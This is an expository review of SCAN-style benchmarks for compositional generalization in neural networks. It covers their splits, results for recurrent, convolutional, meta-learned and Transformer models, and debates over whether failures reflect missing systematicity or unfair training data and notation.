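# What SCAN-style tests of compositional generalization leave out

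## The SCAN task, its relatives and the terms of the debate

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who knows the word "twice" and learns a made-up verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2018) opened *Generalization without Systematicity* with this example and built a small artificial task, SCAN, to test whether neural networks could do the same. SCAN became the model for a family of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. Researchers still disagree about what scores on these benchmarks mean.

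Compositional generalization covers two abilities, systematicity and productivity. Systematicity is the ability to use a known part in any combination the rules allow, so that whoever understands "walk twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice". Productivity is the ability to handle expressions longer or more deeply nested than any met in training, such as "He believes that she knows that it's raining" for a learner who has seen only "She knows that it's raining". A learner could handle every new pairing of words and still fail on a sentence with eight clauses, so Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues test the two abilities separately in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019). They also regard productivity as the more controversial notion, since nobody can prove that a natural language contains infinitely many sentences. Many papers loosely call the whole subject "systematic generalization".

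The word "systematicity" comes from an argument about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the program of explaining thought by networks of simple connected units. They observed that no speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but fails to understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorized a phrase book might be in that position, because one can learn any entry without learning the rest, but real speakers never are. They explained this by saying that sentences, and the thoughts behind them, have parts, and that the same rules put "John" or "the girl" into either position, so anyone who can form one of the two thoughts can form the other. A network without such parts could turn out "punctate", able to represent the first thought but not the second, and a theory that allows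 punctate minds does not explain why none exist. Fodor and Pylyshyn had a parallel argument from productivity but chose not to rest their case on it, because a connectionist could deny that human abilities are really unbounded, whereas they thought nobody could plausibly deny systematicity. The only role they left for networks was as the machinery in which a symbol-processing mind might run.

According to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, critics have usually replied either that specialized networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed or that people can be less systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that in 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking whether a theory built on networks could explain why minds are systematic. They never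 denied that a network could behave systematically. A benchmark measures behavior, so even a perfect score would leave the question of explanation open. A poor score shows directly only that one kind of network, trained in one way, did not generalize.

### The SCAN language

SCAN is a simplified version of CommAI, an earlier set of navigation tasks. The learner receives a command in a small subset of English and must produce the matching sequence of actions. The commands use 13 words: the verbs "jump", "walk", "run", "look" and "turn", the directions "left" and "right", the modifiers "opposite" and "around", the repeaters "twice" and "thrice", and the connectives "and" and "after". The outputs use six actions: JUMP, WALK, RUN, LOOK, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

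A command in the grammar starts with a verb, which may stand alone or take a direction, except that "turn" always needs one. "Opposite" or "around" may come between the verb and its direction. "Twice" or "thrice" may follow the resulting phrase, and a single "and" or "after" may join two such phrases. The grammar has no recursion (no rule that can apply to its own result), so the language is finite. Four verbs alone, ten pairs of verb and direction, and the same ten pairs with "opposite" and again with "around" make 34 phrases. Each can occur plain, with "twice" or with "thrice", which makes 102. Those 102 phrases alone, plus 102 × 102 pairs joined by "and" and as many joined by "after", make 20,910 commands.

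A second set of rules gives each command its translation:

| Pattern | Translation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| verb + direction | one turn, then the action | "jump left" → LTURN JUMP |
| verb + "opposite" + direction | two turns, then the action | "jump opposite left" → LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| verb + "around" + direction | a turn and the action, four times over | "jump around right" → RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
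| x "twice", x "thrice" | the translation of x, two or three times | "jump thrice" → JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| x "and" y | x, then y | "jump and walk" → JUMP WALK |
| x "after" y | y, then x | "jump after walk" → WALK JUMP |

Unlike the other verbs, "turn" adds no action beyond the turning itself. "Turn left" is LTURN, "turn opposite left" is LTURN LTURN, and "turn around left" is LTURN four times.

Take the command "jump opposite left twice after run around right". Its translation goes as follows.

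1. "After" splits the command in two and reverses the order, so "run around right" comes first and "jump opposite left twice" second.
2. "Run around right" becomes RTURN RUN RTURN RUN RTURN RUN RTURN RUN.
3. "Jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP.
4. "Twice" repeats that piece: LTURN LTURN JUMP LTURN LTURN JUMP.
5. Joined in the order from step 1, the answer is RTURN RUN RTURN RUN RTURN RUN RTURN RUN LTURN LTURN JUMP LTURN LTURN JUMP.

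Eight words have turned into fourteen actions. The longest commands have nine words, and the longest outputs run to 48 actions.

### Training and scoring

The network is trained only on pairs of commands and their correct action sequences. It isn't given the grammar or the translation rules, so it has to learn the regularities from the pairs. Lake and Baroni used sequence-to-sequence networks, a design then common in machine translation, which link an encoder to a decoder. The encoder takes in the command word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers. The decoder starts from those numbers and produces one action at a time until it outputs an end-of-sequence marker. During training, a program compares the output with the correct sequence and slightly adjusts the connection strengths in both parts to make the correct actions more probable. Lake and Baroni repeated this step 100,000 times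 for each network. Their networks were recurrent, meaning that they carry a running state from one word to the next. Later studies more often train Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, on the same kind of pairs.

The decoder takes each action it produces as input for the next one. In about half of the training steps, Lake and Baroni gave it the correct previous action instead of its own. At test time it always receives its own previous action, so an early mistake can cause errors in all the actions that follow.

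The metric is exact-match accuracy, the share of test items whose whole output equals the reference output. A network that gets thirteen of the fourteen actions above right scores zero for that command, the same as one that gets every action wrong.

### What the splits hold out

Researchers train the network on some of SCAN's 20,910 commands and test it on others. This division is called a split, and the choice of split can make the test easy or very hard.

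The random split assigns 80% of the commands to training and 20% to the test. Each test command is new, but its parts appear in the training commands. Lake and Baroni give the example of "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". The training commands contain "jump opposite right after" and "after walk around right thrice" 83 times each.

In the length split, the training set contains all 16,990 commands that require up to 22 actions. The test set contains the other 3,920, which require 24 to 48 (no command requires exactly 23). For example, "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" is in the test set because it requires 25 actions. The split targets productivity but does not isolate it perfectly. "Jump around left thrice" requires 24 actions by itself, so phrases that combine "jump", "walk", "run" or "look" with both "around" and "thrice" appear only in the test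 set. The test therefore includes a new combination of words as well as longer action sequences.

The add-jump split comes closest to the "dax" example. Training includes the bare command "jump" and every command that does not contain the word. The test consists of the 7,706 longer commands that do, such as "jump twice" or "jump opposite left and run twice". To make sure the network learned the word well, Lake and Baroni repeated the bare command until it made up about a tenth of the training presentations. They also ran a companion test with "turn left" in place of "jump". The important difference is that the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP occurs only in the translation of "jump".

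Add-jump requires a network both to learn a new word from a single context and to combine it with others. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, wanted a test in which every word was already well practiced. Their around-right split holds out all 4,476 commands in which "around right" follows "jump", "walk", "run" or "look". Training still includes "jump around left", "walk right" and "jump opposite right", so the network has seen "around" and "right" many times, but never side by side. To succeed, it has to use the symmetry between left and right throughout the language. Loula and colleagues removed "turn around right" from both training and test because "turn" follows a different pattern. For comparison, they also built a milder split that holds out only "jump around right" and keeps "around right" with the other three verbs in training, as well as one split that holds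 out the plain combination of a verb with "right" and another that holds out "opposite right".

### The other benchmarks

Later tests also left deliberate gaps in the training set but used different material. In PCFG SET, by Hupkes and colleagues, named after the probabilistic context-free grammar that generates it, the inputs are instructions for editing strings of letters. For example, "append swap F G H , repeat I J" produces "H G F I J I J". Here "swap" exchanges the first and last letters of its string, "repeat" writes the other string twice, and "append" joins the results. Unlike SCAN, PCFG SET allows instructions to be nested to any depth.

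*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved closer to natural language. The task is to turn an English sentence into a logical form, a formula that states who did what. For example, "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁). COGS tests lexical and structural generalization. Lexical generalization means using a known word in a new position, such as "hedgehog" as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training. Structural generalization means using a known phrase structure in a new position or at a new depth. The training sentences nest clauses and phrases up to two levels deep, and the test sentences nest them three to twelve levels deep.

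CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) pairs English questions with database queries. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) also calculated how to split the data between training and test, rather than choosing by hand what to leave out of training. Their method looks for a split in which both sets contain the same basic elements at nearly the same frequencies, but the combinations differ as much as possible. For example, a network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Keysers and colleagues applied the same method to SCAN.

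SCAN maps one string of symbols to another, with no world in which the commands could be carried out. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) adds such a world in gSCAN, or grounded SCAN. The input is a command and a grid of colored shapes, and the correct actions for walking to "the red small circle" depend on the circles' positions and sizes.

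*A Minimalist Dataset for Systematic Generalization of Perception, Syntax, and Semantics* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduces HINT, a dataset of handwritten arithmetic. Each input is an image of an expression, such as (3+2)×8, and the output is its value, in this case 40. The training data doesn't include the intermediate steps.

### Three simplifications and the reasons for them

Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, identify three simplifications in work of this kind. First, composition is mostly linear, or what they call elemental. The result of a combination follows from the results of its parts, which have little or no effect on one another. Second, researchers often judge generalization by length, testing on sequences longer than those in training. Third, goals are often action-explicit, meaning that the input already states which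 actions to perform and in what order. Given "jump twice after walk", for example, the learner only has to spell out the actions.

Designers had good reasons for all this, mainly control. Lake and Baroni valued SCAN's simplicity because it let them study generalization in a controlled setup. Kim and Linzen generated their sentences from rules so that they could decide exactly what a learner had seen and include constructions too rare to count on in ordinary text. Hupkes and colleagues explain that, without such control, a network trained on natural text may fail because little in the text required it to learn composition, or succeed by memory and shortcuts, and one can't tell why from the score. For CFQ, Keysers and colleagues explicitly required every generating rule to work the same way wherever it applied, with no "if-then-else". This makes elements and combinations easy to count, but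 it also excludes rules whose effect depends on their surroundings.

The other reasons are practical. Each SCAN command has a single correct action sequence, so a program can score thousands of answers by comparing strings. Where many answers are right, the program has to carry out each proposed answer and check where it leads. Qi and colleagues point out that few tasks combine scoring of that kind with automatic generation of examples and a definite list of atomic actions (basic steps that the task doesn't break down further). Writing computer code, for instance, has no agreed list of atomic actions, and in spreadsheet editing, devising actions that affect one another in interesting ways takes a lot of human work. Length also carries over from task to task, whereas most criteria for systematic generalization are specific to one benchmark. Qi and colleagues count productivity as the only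 criterion widely used across benchmarks.

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from the results. Lake and Baroni took the failures as a sign that the networks could not extract systematic rules, and Goodale and Mascarenhas still consider Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge unmet. A second group explains the results by the training data and the form of the task. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that incidental details in the notation of COGS's logical forms strongly affect scores, and Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks compose much better when their training gives them the right incentives and practice. Third, Qi and colleagues argue that the tests leave out the hardest part of compositional generalization, which is working out how actions affect one another and finding the actions that lead to a given result.

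## The view that these tests expose a real lack of systematicity

Researchers who hold this view agree that SCAN is easy, and their argument depends on it. Failing an easy test can prove a good deal, whereas passing one proves little because a learner can usually pass in several ways. Suppose a learner knows that "jump" means JUMP and has the rule that "x twice" means doing x two times, whatever x is. Then it has everything it needs for "jump twice". If it gets "jump" right and "jump twice" wrong, it doesn't have the rule. Even if it gets "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice" right every time, it must be using something narrower than the rule.

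Lake and Baroni wrote the rule as translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x), where x is a variable that any suitable phrase can fill. They also considered the objection that the failure may be unsurprising, because machine learning normally works well only when the test examples resemble the training examples, and the add-jump split deliberately breaks that condition. They replied that the training and test sets differ only on the surface. For a learner that works with rules, "jump twice" is one more case of a pattern that the training commands illustrate repeatedly with other verbs.

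### Recurrent and convolutional networks on SCAN

The evidence from 2018 and 2019 comes from networks that researchers have since largely replaced, but the errors are still instructive. Lake and Baroni tried 180 recurrent designs and trained each one five times. Some were simple recurrent networks, and the others were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) or GRUs (gated recurrent units), which have gates that regulate how much the network keeps from one step to the next. The best design overall was an LSTM with two layers of 200 units, which scored 99.7% on the random split.

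On add-jump, the same LSTM scored 0.08%, and the best of the 180 designs scored 1.2%. In a typical run, the LSTM handled only two of the 7,706 test commands correctly: "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both begin with a plain JUMP and continue with a phrase that needs no new combination. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (Baroni, 2019) cites a later, more carefully tuned recurrent network that reached 12.5%.

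The LSTM did much better on the companion test with "turn left", scoring about 90%. In a typical run it made 45 errors, all on commands joining two phrases, one of which was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". As Lake and Baroni remark, it is hard to imagine a person who understands the longer command but not the shorter one.

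They also compared the lists of numbers the encoder produced for different commands, on a scale where 1 means two lists point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65). The closest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had learned to output JUMP for "jump", but its encoding of the word had little in common with those of the other verbs.

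A small translation experiment gave a similar result. Lake and Baroni trained a network on 10,000 short English–French sentence pairs, plus a thousand repetitions of "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste"). The network then translated only one of eight simple variations, "he is daxy", correctly. It translated all eight correctly with "tired" in place of "daxy", but "tired" had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

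These findings leave the add-jump result open to another reading. Loula and colleagues wrote that the network's trouble with "jump" arguably has more to do with learning a new word quickly than with composition in the strict sense. Baroni grants that a learner who has only seen "jump" on its own could reasonably conclude that it doesn't combine like other verbs.

Lake and Baroni had already tested part of this by adding a few composed "jump" commands to the training set. The network that had done best on add-jump scored 38.3% on the remaining commands with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. If the network had already learned the rules and lacked only a hint that "jump" is an ordinary verb, a handful of examples should have been enough, but its score climbed gradually as the number of examples grew.

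The around-right split answers the objection more directly, because every word in it is well practiced. Loula and colleagues used the same two-layer LSTM and found the following accuracies:

| Held out of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "jump around right" only | 98.43% |
| "opposite right" after any of the four verbs | 47.62% |
| "right" directly after any of the four verbs | 23.49% |
| "around right" after any of the four verbs | 2.46% |

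In the third row, the network was trained on "run left", "run opposite right" and "jump around right", but still usually failed on commands containing the simpler phrase "run right". So its failures aren't limited to building phrases longer than those it has seen. Its errors on "around right" were also inconsistent. It translated "jump right after walk around right" correctly, but when given "walk around right" alone, it replaced one of the four right turns with a left turn.

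Loula and colleagues then tested how much extra training data the network needed. When training included "around right" with a single verb, the network handled "jump around right" almost perfectly. Including that verb added about 1,100 commands to the training set. Here too, the network improved by training on more examples. Accuracy was about 70% with only 64 of these commands and peaked at 512.

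Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, tested a convolutional network, which processes neighboring words together in windows of fixed width and carries no running state. They tried about 2,500 settings of an existing machine translation model, without redesigning it. The best results were 69.2% on add-jump and 56.7% on around-right. The model had no added symbolic machinery, so the near-zero scores of 2018 reflect limits of those recurrent networks, not of neural networks in general.

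Dessì and Baroni found that the convolutional network's errors on SCAN were spread fairly evenly across words. Each SCAN rule belongs to a particular word, so if the network had learned some rules and missed others, for instance "twice" but not "thrice", its errors should have clustered on certain words. Dessì and Baroni also found pairs of commands that differ in one verb, where the network got one right and the other wrong. It translated "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run", and it succeeded with "run around right" but stopped too early on "walk around right".

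Such pairs are better evidence for the view than any of the low scores. A low score can have many causes, including a poor choice of settings. But "walk" and "run" occur in the same positions throughout SCAN, and no rule of the language treats them differently. A network that gets one right and the other wrong is not applying those rules, whether its overall score is 1% or 69%. Dessì and Baroni also concluded, more cautiously, that a network can generalize considerably without anything like rules, so the line between matching patterns and composing symbols may be less sharp than people in the debate assume.

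### Mixing and matching familiar pieces

If the networks learned no rules, their near-perfect scores on the random split need another explanation. Lake and Baroni proposed that the networks "mix and match" pieces they practiced in training, and therefore fail when the rules require an answer that can't be assembled from those pieces.

The random split suits this strategy well. Lake and Baroni retrained their best network on smaller and smaller shares of the commands. With 1% of them, about 210 examples, it scored about 5% on new commands, with 2% about 54%, and with 4% about 93%. Even at 2%, every test phrase without "and" or "after" also occurred in the training set, eight times on average, so the network mostly had to join two phrases it had already seen rather than work out a new one.

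The around-right results also fit this view. A network trained on "run around right" can produce the actions for "jump around right" by replacing RUN with JUMP. If its training never included "around right" with any verb, it has no sequence to adapt and would have to build one from the meanings of "around" and "right".

Baroni describes this kind of generalization as fuzzy and based on similarity, and stresses how much it can achieve. The networks of 2019 translated text well and could often tell grammatical nonsense sentences from ungrammatical ones. He concludes that networks can handle new material productively without being compositional, and suggests that linguists study how they do it, since human language also has many partly regular patterns.

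The account also makes a prediction about other networks. A network's accuracy should depend on how much of a problem's structure it has practiced if it mixes and matches, and on whether it has the rules the problem calls for if it uses rules.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

The strongest counterexample comes from Lake and Baroni themselves. In 2018 they suggested "learning to learn", which means training a network on many small learning problems with similar rules so that it has to discover what the problems have in common. They did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) and called the method meta-learning for compositionality.

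Training consists of 100,000 episodes, and each episode is a tiny language. A program draws a hidden grammar at random, with four plain words that each stand for a color and three function words that rearrange or repeat the colors of the words around them. The network receives 14 study examples from this language and has to answer 10 new queries. It never sees the grammar. In one such language, the plain words include "dax" (RED), "wif" (GREEN) and "lug" (BLUE), and the function words work like this:

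- "fep" repeats the preceding color three times, so "dax fep" is RED RED RED.
- "blicket" puts the color on its right between two copies of the color on its left, so "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN.
- "kiki" swaps whatever stands on its two sides, so "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED.

The query "wif blicket dax kiki lug" combines two of these. "Kiki" applies last, so the output for "wif blicket dax", GREEN RED GREEN, swaps places with BLUE, and the answer is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

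The same made-up words have different meanings in the next episode, so memorizing them is useless. To do well over many episodes, the network must get better at inferring meanings from the study examples and combining them. The network is an ordinary Transformer with about 1.4 million adjustable connection strengths, or weights, which is tiny by current standards. It takes in the query and all the study examples as one long string. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network can learn about a new language only from that string.

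Lake and Baroni tested 25 people recruited online on the language above, with the words and colors shuffled for each person. In 2018, they had only "suspected" that people would have no trouble with a test like add-jump. The participants gave exactly the right answer in 80.7% of cases, and in 72.5% of the cases that required longer outputs than any in the study examples. Many of their mistakes followed a pattern. Some people translated each word into one color, as if there were no function words, and some kept the colors in the order of the words when they should have swapped them.

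When Lake and Baroni sampled from the network's likely answers, 82.4% were right, or 77.8% for the longer outputs, and the errors were often of the same two kinds that people made. The match with human performance is close partly because the researchers had replaced the correct answer with a typical human mistake in a fifth of the training queries, a proportion they chose to reflect the human error rate. The results for the network's single most probable answers are more telling. The best training run got every query right, while a Transformer of the same design trained only on the 14 study examples got none right in any of ten attempts.

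The method also worked on some SCAN tests. Lake and Baroni turned SCAN into episodes by shuffling the meanings of the verbs and of "left" and "right", while words such as "twice" and "around" kept theirs. Ordinary training gave the same kind of Transformer error rates of 99.27% on add-jump and 51.13% on around-right. With the episodes, these fell to 0.22% and 0.04%. The shuffling gives the network practice in what add-jump tests, using verbs whose meanings it has only just inferred. The error rate was 0.87% on COGS's lexical tests, but 100% on SCAN's length split and on COGS's three tests of new sentence structures.

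This training method is a serious challenge to Fodor and Pylyshyn. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains that a single network that composes would not contradict them. A method that reliably produces such networks would, so the dispute is about how reliable this one is.

Lake and Baroni wrote that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its queries differ from the study examples, but does not automatically extend to kinds of generalization the network has not practiced. They also noted that nobody had tested it on the full complexity of natural language. They did not offer it as an account of how children learn, since children do not practice on thousands of random grammars.

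Goodale and Mascarenhas think these limits defeat the larger claim. They report that the network has trouble with rules even slightly different from those in training, and behaves unsystematically on many problems of the familiar kind. They also ask why the training should guarantee systematic behavior, and illustrate what is missing with a language whose only sentences are "a R a", "a R b", "b R a" and "b R b". A speaker could manage with a bare list of these sentences, but only an analysis into two terms and a relation explains why every speaker has exactly these four.

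### A closer test of the meta-trained network

The most detailed re-examination is by Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They distinguish three levels of evidence that a network composes:

- **Benchmark evidence** is accuracy on new problems of the same kind as the training problems.
- **Behavioral evidence** comes from changing the structure of the problems in controlled ways and checking whether the network still applies the rules it has been shown.
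- **Grammar-level evidence** would mean recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and showing that it accounts for the answers.

They rebuilt Lake and Baroni's Transformer, trained an LSTM the same way for comparison, and tested three networks that Lake and Baroni had released. On the benchmark of 2,000 queries from 200 new grammars, the rebuilt Transformer scored 95.2% and the LSTM 87.8%.

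Willkomm and colleagues then checked how new those grammars were. If we ignore which made-up word stands for what, 178 of the 200 use a combination of three function rules that already occurs in the training grammars. Another 21 combine familiar rules in a new way, and only one contains a new rule. So the benchmark mostly tests whether the network can put new words into structures it has practiced. The overall score also averages over large differences in accuracy. The Transformer got over 99% of the simplest queries right, but only 74.0% of those in which the main function word can take whole phrases on both sides.

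#### Rules of an unpracticed form

All of the training grammars share certain restrictions. A function word takes one or two arguments (the words or phrases it operates on) and comes right after the first. It uses every argument at least once, and its output has at least two colors. Willkomm and colleagues broke these restrictions one at a time. The study examples demonstrated the changed rule, so a learner could work it out from them. Here are the Transformer's results, with made-up examples in which "zup" is the function word:

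| Rule | Example | Study examples reproduced | New queries correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced form, two arguments | "dax zup wif" → GREEN RED RED | 100% | 95% |
| Function word first, one argument | "zup dax" → RED RED | 91% | 45% |
| Function word first, two arguments | "zup dax wif" → GREEN RED | 69% | 13% |
| Function word last, two arguments | "dax wif zup" → GREEN RED | 68% | 15% |
| Three arguments | "dax zup wif lug" → BLUE RED GREEN | 100% | 34% |
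| Second argument ignored | "dax zup wif" → RED RED | 100% | 31% |
| Single argument returned unchanged | "dax zup" → RED | 38% | 6% |
| Only the first argument returned | "dax zup wif" → RED | 24% | 1% |

The rows for three arguments and for the ignored argument isolate a failure to extend a rule to new cases, because the network reproduced the study examples almost perfectly (third column) but still failed on most new queries (fourth column). In some other conditions, it often failed to reproduce even the study examples, although their answers were part of its input, so its errors on new queries there could have another cause.

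Willkomm and colleagues also tested whether any unfamiliar rule would cause trouble. They used 19 rules that produce seven colors in patterns that the training grammars pair with other types of function word but never with this one. The Transformer scored 95% on these and 96% on comparable familiar rules. So it could handle new pairings of practiced components, but not a change to a single property that had been constant in training, even when the study examples demonstrated both equally often. The mix-and-match account would predict this.

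The wrong answers show how strongly the practiced forms constrain the network. When the study examples showed that "dax zup" means just RED, the Transformers usually answered RED RED. In another test, the study examples implied that "dax" alone means two colors, such as BLUE YELLOW. The Transformer reproduced all 14 study examples in 328 of 1,000 such episodes, and in all 328 it answered the query "dax" with a single color.

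These failures confirm Lake and Baroni's warning that their method would not extend to unpracticed forms. The more damaging results come from problems within the range of training. For example, Willkomm and colleagues tested a rule that swaps the phrases on either side of a function word, using only seven-word queries. The Transformer got 74–78% right when one of the phrases was a single word, and only 36–51% when both were longer.

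#### Right parts and a wrong whole

The most striking test combines two practiced rules. The function word "f" swaps what is on either side of it, and "g" keeps the order. Here the plain words a, b, c and d stand for the colors A, B, C and D. The answer to the query "a f b g c f d" depends on how one brackets it, which depends on the order of the rules in the hidden grammar. When the rule for f comes before the rule for g, the bracketing is (a f (b g c)) f d, and the answer follows in three steps.

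1. "b g c" keeps its order and gives B C.
2. "a f (b g c)" swaps A with B C and gives B C A.
3. The last "f" swaps B C A with D and gives D B C A.

With g before f, the bracketing would be (a f b) g (c f d) and the answer would be B A D C. The study examples determine which order applies. For every set of examples, Willkomm and colleagues listed all the grammars in this family that fit the set and confirmed that these grammars all give the same answer to each query.

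They then asked three questions with the same study examples. The inner question was "a f b g c", with the answer B C A. The outer question, "b c a f d", supplied the inner result and left only the last swap. The third question was the full query. The Transformer answered both the inner and outer questions correctly in 98.8% of 5,000 cases, and the full query in none. In a mirror-image version, with f and g exchanged, it answered both parts correctly in every case and the full query in 2.6%.

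The obvious alternative explanations for the network's failure on the full queries don't work. The network reproduced every study example and correctly answered every query of the form "a f b f c f d", which has the same length and number of function words as the full queries. Nor do the human-like mistakes in Lake and Baroni's training data explain the failure, since a released network trained without them scored 0% and 2.0% on the two full queries. In about 80% of cases, the rebuilt Transformer answered the full query with D C B A, a complete reversal that would be correct if every function word were "f". The LSTM seldom got both parts right, so its failures on the full query are uninformative.

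This is a clear failure by the definition of systematicity used in this debate, because both rules are known, the grammar allows the combination, and the query is no longer than those in training. It also makes the 2018 argument stronger. In the add-jump test, the network had arguably never learned what sort of word "jump" was, whereas here it had shown that it could do each step separately when given the same examples.

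#### What the tests leave open

Behavioral tests of this kind can show that a network fails to apply the rules consistently, but they cannot confirm that it succeeds, since a network might pass them all without using the rules. Confirming that would take grammar-level evidence, which Willkomm and colleagues did not seek. They also trained each configuration only once, although the three released networks behave similarly. They suggest that larger models trained on ordinary text may have a similar problem, but they did not test any.

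The results also don't rule out that more varied training could repair the failure. Griffiths, Lake and others who emphasize incentives and practice would expect it to help. Willkomm and colleagues reply that practicing the failed combination would add one more familiar structure, but not the ability to derive such structures from their parts. Their test can measure whether broader training removes the failure or merely moves it to other combinations, but nobody has yet reported the result.

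The largest gap is that nobody has tested people on the unpracticed rule forms or the two-rule chain. Lake and Baroni claimed that their network generalizes as people do, not that it never errs. Their human participants erred in about a fifth of cases, on a task whose study examples showed which function to apply last in the combinations tested. Many people might also get the chain wrong, since they would have to infer a bracketing for three function words from examples that contain fewer. It would be more surprising if they got both parts right but almost never the whole chain, because a person can work out the inner part, write it down and go on from there. The network answered each query separately, without access to its other answers. The chain result counts against the claim that the network learned the rules, but it can't show that the network is less systematic than people until someone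 runs the same experiment with them.

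## The view that failure on these tests reflects the training data

Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argue that some tests require a rule that the training data do not determine. They use English adjectives as an example. Most can go either after "is" or before a noun, as in "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat", but some can go in only one of these positions. People say "the cat is asleep" but never "the asleep cat". A learner who has met a new adjective only after "is" therefore can't tell whether it also goes before a noun.

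Researchers who take this view accept the low scores on SCAN and COGS but question what they show about networks. They argue that a network that fails a split has learned a different rule from the one the designers intended, which counts against the network only if the training data favored the designers' rule. A network may also have learned a suitable rule but be marked wrong because of an incidental feature of the output format, since exact-match scoring allows no deviation. Researchers can check both explanations by changing the data or the format while keeping the network the same.

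### When is a test fair?

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) formalized the complaint in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They describe a task as a tree with the parts of the input at the bottom. Each node above them has a function that computes a new value from the values below it, and the value at the top is the answer.

They then define a very simple learner, in effect a recursive lookup table. It receives the tree and, for every training example, the correct value at every node. It records what each function returned for each input, and at test time it works up the tree using only these records. A training set is fair if this learner gets the whole task right, which requires the training examples to show every function applied to every input it can receive.

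Their illustration uses eight logical formulas, such as T ⇒ ¬F, where T means true and F means false. The arrow means "if … then" and gives F only for T ⇒ F. The sign ¬ reverses the value after it, and ε leaves it unchanged. Four formulas are enough for a fair training set:

| Training formula | Inner step | Outer step |
|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | εF = F | T ⇒ F = F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | ¬F = T | T ⇒ T = T |
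| F ⇒ ¬T | ¬T = F | F ⇒ F = T |
| F ⇒ εT | εT = T | F ⇒ T = T |

The formula T ⇒ ¬T is not among them, but the learner can still solve it. The third row gives ¬T = F and the first gives T ⇒ F = F, so the answer is F. The other three test formulas can be solved the same way.

Without the third row, the training set is unfair. The learner has no example of ¬T, and the remaining rows also fit a language in which ¬ always gives T. A network that answers T to T ⇒ ¬T would be wrong by the designers' rule but consistent with its training data. Geiger and colleagues show that two earlier projects on logical inference used unfair tests of this kind.

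This definition of a fair test is very strict. A test can combine steps in new ways, but each function must already have been applied to the same input in training. In SCAN's add-jump split, "twice" is never applied to JUMP during training, so a lookup table has no entry for "jump twice" and the split is unfair by this definition. But the ability to apply "twice" to any action is what Lake and Baroni wanted to test.

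Failure on a fair test, where the training data are sufficient, is therefore harder to blame on the data. Geiger and colleagues reported such failures in the same paper that defined fairness. Their networks had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". The networks trained on 500,000 sentence pairs, with correct answers for the parts of each pair as well as the whole. Four standard designs scored between 47% and 54%, where guessing would give about 33%. Two designs with the task's tree structure built in scored 80% and 90%. Geiger and colleagues attributed the failures to the architecture of the standard networks, none of which was a Transformer.

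### Notation and training settings

Some of the obstacles in COGS have little to do with meaning. Its logical forms number each variable by the position of a word in the sentence. The network must reproduce these numbers exactly, although consistently renaming a variable, such as changing truck(x) to truck(y), wouldn't change the meaning. Sentences with more deeply nested clauses are longer, so their logical forms can contain numbers that the network never produced in training. A network that treats each number as a separate symbol can't output the right one, even if it represents the sentence's meaning correctly.

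In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts tried a much smaller change. COGS writes each variable as three symbols: an "x", an underscore and a number. They removed the "x" and the underscore, which are the same in every variable, and trained each network 20 times. The Transformer's average accuracy rose from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences whose object was a name it had seen only in isolation, and from 74.4% to 91.9% when it had seen the name only as a subject. An LSTM did not improve on either test, and the change alone made no significant difference on the structural tests.

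A new format can also make a task too easy. When other researchers rewrote COGS without variables, scores rose sharply. *ReCOGS* points out that this format represents "a zebra needs to walk" as "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", with nothing to show that the two zebras are the same. Some of the improvement came from leaving out this difficult part of the meaning.

Training settings mattered even more. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, which ends training once results stop improving on held-out examples of the familiar kind. Networks master those examples long before they stop improving on new combinations. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, turned off early stopping in the original code, and accuracy on COGS rose from 35% to 65%. Further adjustments, including a different scaling of the numbers that encode words and positions, raised it to 81%. On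 PCFG SET, longer training and a modified Transformer raised accuracy from 72% to 96% on the systematicity split and from 50% to 85% on the productivity split. Nearly every version scored close to 100% on the usual validation examples, so those scores hardly reflected these differences.

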